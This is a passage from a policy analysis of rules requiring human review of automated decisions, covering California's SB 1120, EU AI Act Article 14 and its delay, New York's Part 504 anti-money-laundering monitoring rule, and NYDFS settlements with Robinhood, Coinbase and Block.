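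SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, but it does require doctors to consider the patient's history. Signing medical denials in batches, as former Cigna employees described, would seem to break the law, because a doctor who never opened the file can hardly have considered that history. An inspector would need records of how long each file was open to prove a violation.

Other states have since passed similar laws. Arizona's, effective July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making denials, wholly or partly, and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit their use. These laws generally do not cover employers that pay for their workers' health care themselves. No published enforcement action appears to have tested how much time or attention any of these state laws requires from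 reviewers.

### Design rules and published error rates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires the organizations using these systems to assign competent staff with the authority to oversee them. Neither article sets how many decisions those staff must examine, so an organization could have good override controls but too few people to use them.

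The Act also leaves out much of the automation described so far. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud and omits content moderation. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

Article 14 does not apply yet because the EU postponed it through a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and essential services, now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly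 meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. An operator could argue that lowering a confidence threshold changes only a setting and not the design, even though it can move thousands of cases from human review to automated decision.

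The Digital Services Act's reporting rules already apply, and reports made under them showed the fall in TikTok's moderator numbers. The rules don't require a platform to publish its thresholds or the error rate on newly automated cases, so it can cut human review by any amount and still report correctly.

### New York's abandoned ban

In December 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) tried to prohibit coverage creep directly. It proposed a rule, Part 504, on how banks and money transmitters monitor transactions for money laundering. NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* compares the proposal with the final text. The proposal would have barred a firm from changing its monitoring to avoid or reduce reports of suspicious activity, or because the firm "does not have the resources to review the number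 of alerts generated".

According to Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016), NYDFS examiners had found firms changing their programs to minimize alerts because they had too few staff, and the department was "particularly concerned" about it. But the final rule of June 2016 left out the ban on this practice.

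The financial industry had objected that the ban would stop firms from fixing bad alerts. Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule* reports that many institutions complained they could no longer use better technology to avoid flagging innocent transactions. WilmerHale, in *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), likewise interpreted the ban as preventing firms from adjusting their systems when false alarms were common. The Electronic Transactions Association, a trade group for payment companies, warned in its *Letter to New York Department of Financial Services re Proposed Rules* (2016) that firms might be unable to adapt their programs when their risks changed.

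That objection has some merit, because most alerts can be false alarms and clearing them wastes investigators' time. But it applies mainly to the ban on reducing reports. A firm that removes a rule after tests show it catches only innocent customers is acting on evidence, even if it also saves money. NYDFS could have kept a narrower ban that stopped firms from raising thresholds for lack of staff unless tests supported the change. Proving a firm's motive would still have been hard, since U.S. Bank's committee left the real reason for ending its tests out of the minutes.

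In place of the ban, the final rule requires firms to document any part of their monitoring that needs material improvement, along with what they are doing about it, and to let NYDFS inspect the records. The final rule also requires:

- thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity, with documentation of the assumptions behind them;
- testing before and after a monitoring program goes into use, and continuing analysis of whether its thresholds are still relevant;
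- procedures to ensure that the firm defines, controls, reports and audits changes;
- enough funding to comply, and qualified people to review alerts.

Every year the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the program complies. The duties on changes, funding and staff were still in the state's code in March 2024, according to Justia's copy.

A firm can therefore raise a threshold and send fewer alerts to people if it can document and defend the decision. If it does so because it won't pay for investigators, NYDFS can still act under the funding and staffing requirements, but must show that the program was inadequate.

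Part 504 also does not cover federally chartered banks, as WilmerHale points out, so even the original ban would not have applied to the U.S. Bank and TD Bank subsidiaries at the center of the criminal cases.

### Three New York settlements

In a 2022 settlement, NYDFS fined Robinhood Crypto, a fast-growing cryptocurrency broker, $30 million. The company had too few qualified staff, a large backlog of alerts and an "extremely high and arbitrary threshold amount" for generating reports on crypto transactions, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department of Financial Services publishes first crypto industry consent order*. A summary on LexBlog reports that NYDFS found the company had violated Part 504 and made an improper certification for 2019. So a firm can break the rule through its choice of threshold, at least when it is also understaffed.

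But the regulator also wanted more automation. It faulted Robinhood for relying on manual monitoring for too long, according to Clifford Chance's *NYDFS flexes enforcement muscle in crypto markets* (2022). Having people in the process is therefore no defense if they can't keep up with the work.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old, according to NYDFS's *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023). It hired over 1,000 contractors to help (White & Case, *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million Settlement*). An outside audit firm then checked the work of a few contractors who had together reviewed and cleared more than 73,000 alerts. More than half of those clearances failed, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement* (2023).

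The third company, Block, runs the payment service Cash App. Its backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because it failed to predict how many staff it would need, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). With one vendor's data, Block's system raised an alert about a Bitcoin payment only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% "exposure" to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the payment automatically only above 10%. NYDFS objected that Block had set the alert threshold above zero without a risk-based analysis.

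That is the clearest statement in these cases that an operator must justify a threshold with evidence. It rests on New York rules other than Part 504 and concerns transfers that are illegal in any amount, so NYDFS might tolerate more in less serious areas. Block paid $40 million, less than 0.2% of its 2023 revenue of $21.9 billion. All three companies had outgrown their compliance staff. None of the settlements shows what would happen to an established bank that carefully documented a higher threshold and then dismissed some of its investigators.

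### Numerical minimums and notice of changes

None of the laws in the table sets a minimum share of all automated decisions that people must review. The state insurance laws come closest, because they require people to review every denial. Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers per case for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

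UK ministers have the power to define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could require a minimum review time per case without a new Act of Parliament. They could also use this power to weaken the definition.

Another part of US law sets a numerical minimum for audits. The federal Department of Labor requires every state to investigate a random sample of at least 400 unemployment benefit payments a year. The investigating unit must be independent of the staff whose work it checks, and the rule applies whether a person or a computer approved the payment. But Michigan was subject to this rule while its MiDAS system was making false fraud findings. A sample of payments reveals little about people wrongly accused of fraud, so an audit minimum has to cover every type of decision that can do harm.

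None of these laws requires an operator to notify a regulator or the public before loosening a confidence threshold. Part 504 comes closest, but it requires only a record of the change, which an inspector can ask to see later. A regulator that examines a firm every two years could find that the firm had changed a threshold several times. Prompt notice would let the regulator ask for test results while staff could still reverse the change. It would add little work for the firm, which must already document its thresholds.

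### Objections from operators

Operators complain most often about cost. The Electronic Transactions Association argued that New York's rule would impose the same requirements on companies of very different sizes and add a burden without helping law enforcement. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. The UK government expects algorithms that look for welfare fraud to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, so rules that delay such systems can be expensive for the public too.

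Part of this burden comes from uncertainty about what the rules mean, and operators can plan more easily for a numerical requirement than for "meaningful involvement". Many operators also say they already pay for review. In a government survey of UK organizations using AI, 84% said they check its output and 67% said they check it significantly, although these figures are self-reported. The cost is lowest when a law targets one outcome, as SB 1120 does, because the operator can still automate everything else.

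A second objection is that a duty to review more cases creates a backlog when there aren't enough staff to do it. At Block, an average of 129 days passed between an alert and the resulting report, and suspicious customers could keep moving money in the meantime. A law can limit such delays by pairing the review requirement with a deadline. California gives insurers five business days to decide most requests for treatment and 72 hours for urgent ones, so an insurer can't lawfully respond to the clinician requirement by letting requests wait, and has to hire clinicians or approve more requests automatically.

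Operators can also object that reviewers make mistakes, as Coinbase's contractors did, and that a compulsory reviewer may be worse than the software. This matters less to patients when the software has recommended a medical denial. A careless doctor who agrees leaves the patient no worse off than an automatic denial would have, and a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. The objection is stronger where a reviewer can undo a correct decision that protects other people, for example by restoring a post that incites violence or closing an alert about a criminal.

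The best rule would let operators drop a required review once independent audits showed that the machine was more accurate on those cases. California's law has no such exemption, so an insurer must keep a clinician on every medical denial, however accurate its software becomes. The UK has the opposite problem, because an operator can stop reviewing most decisions without first showing that its system decides them as well as people did.
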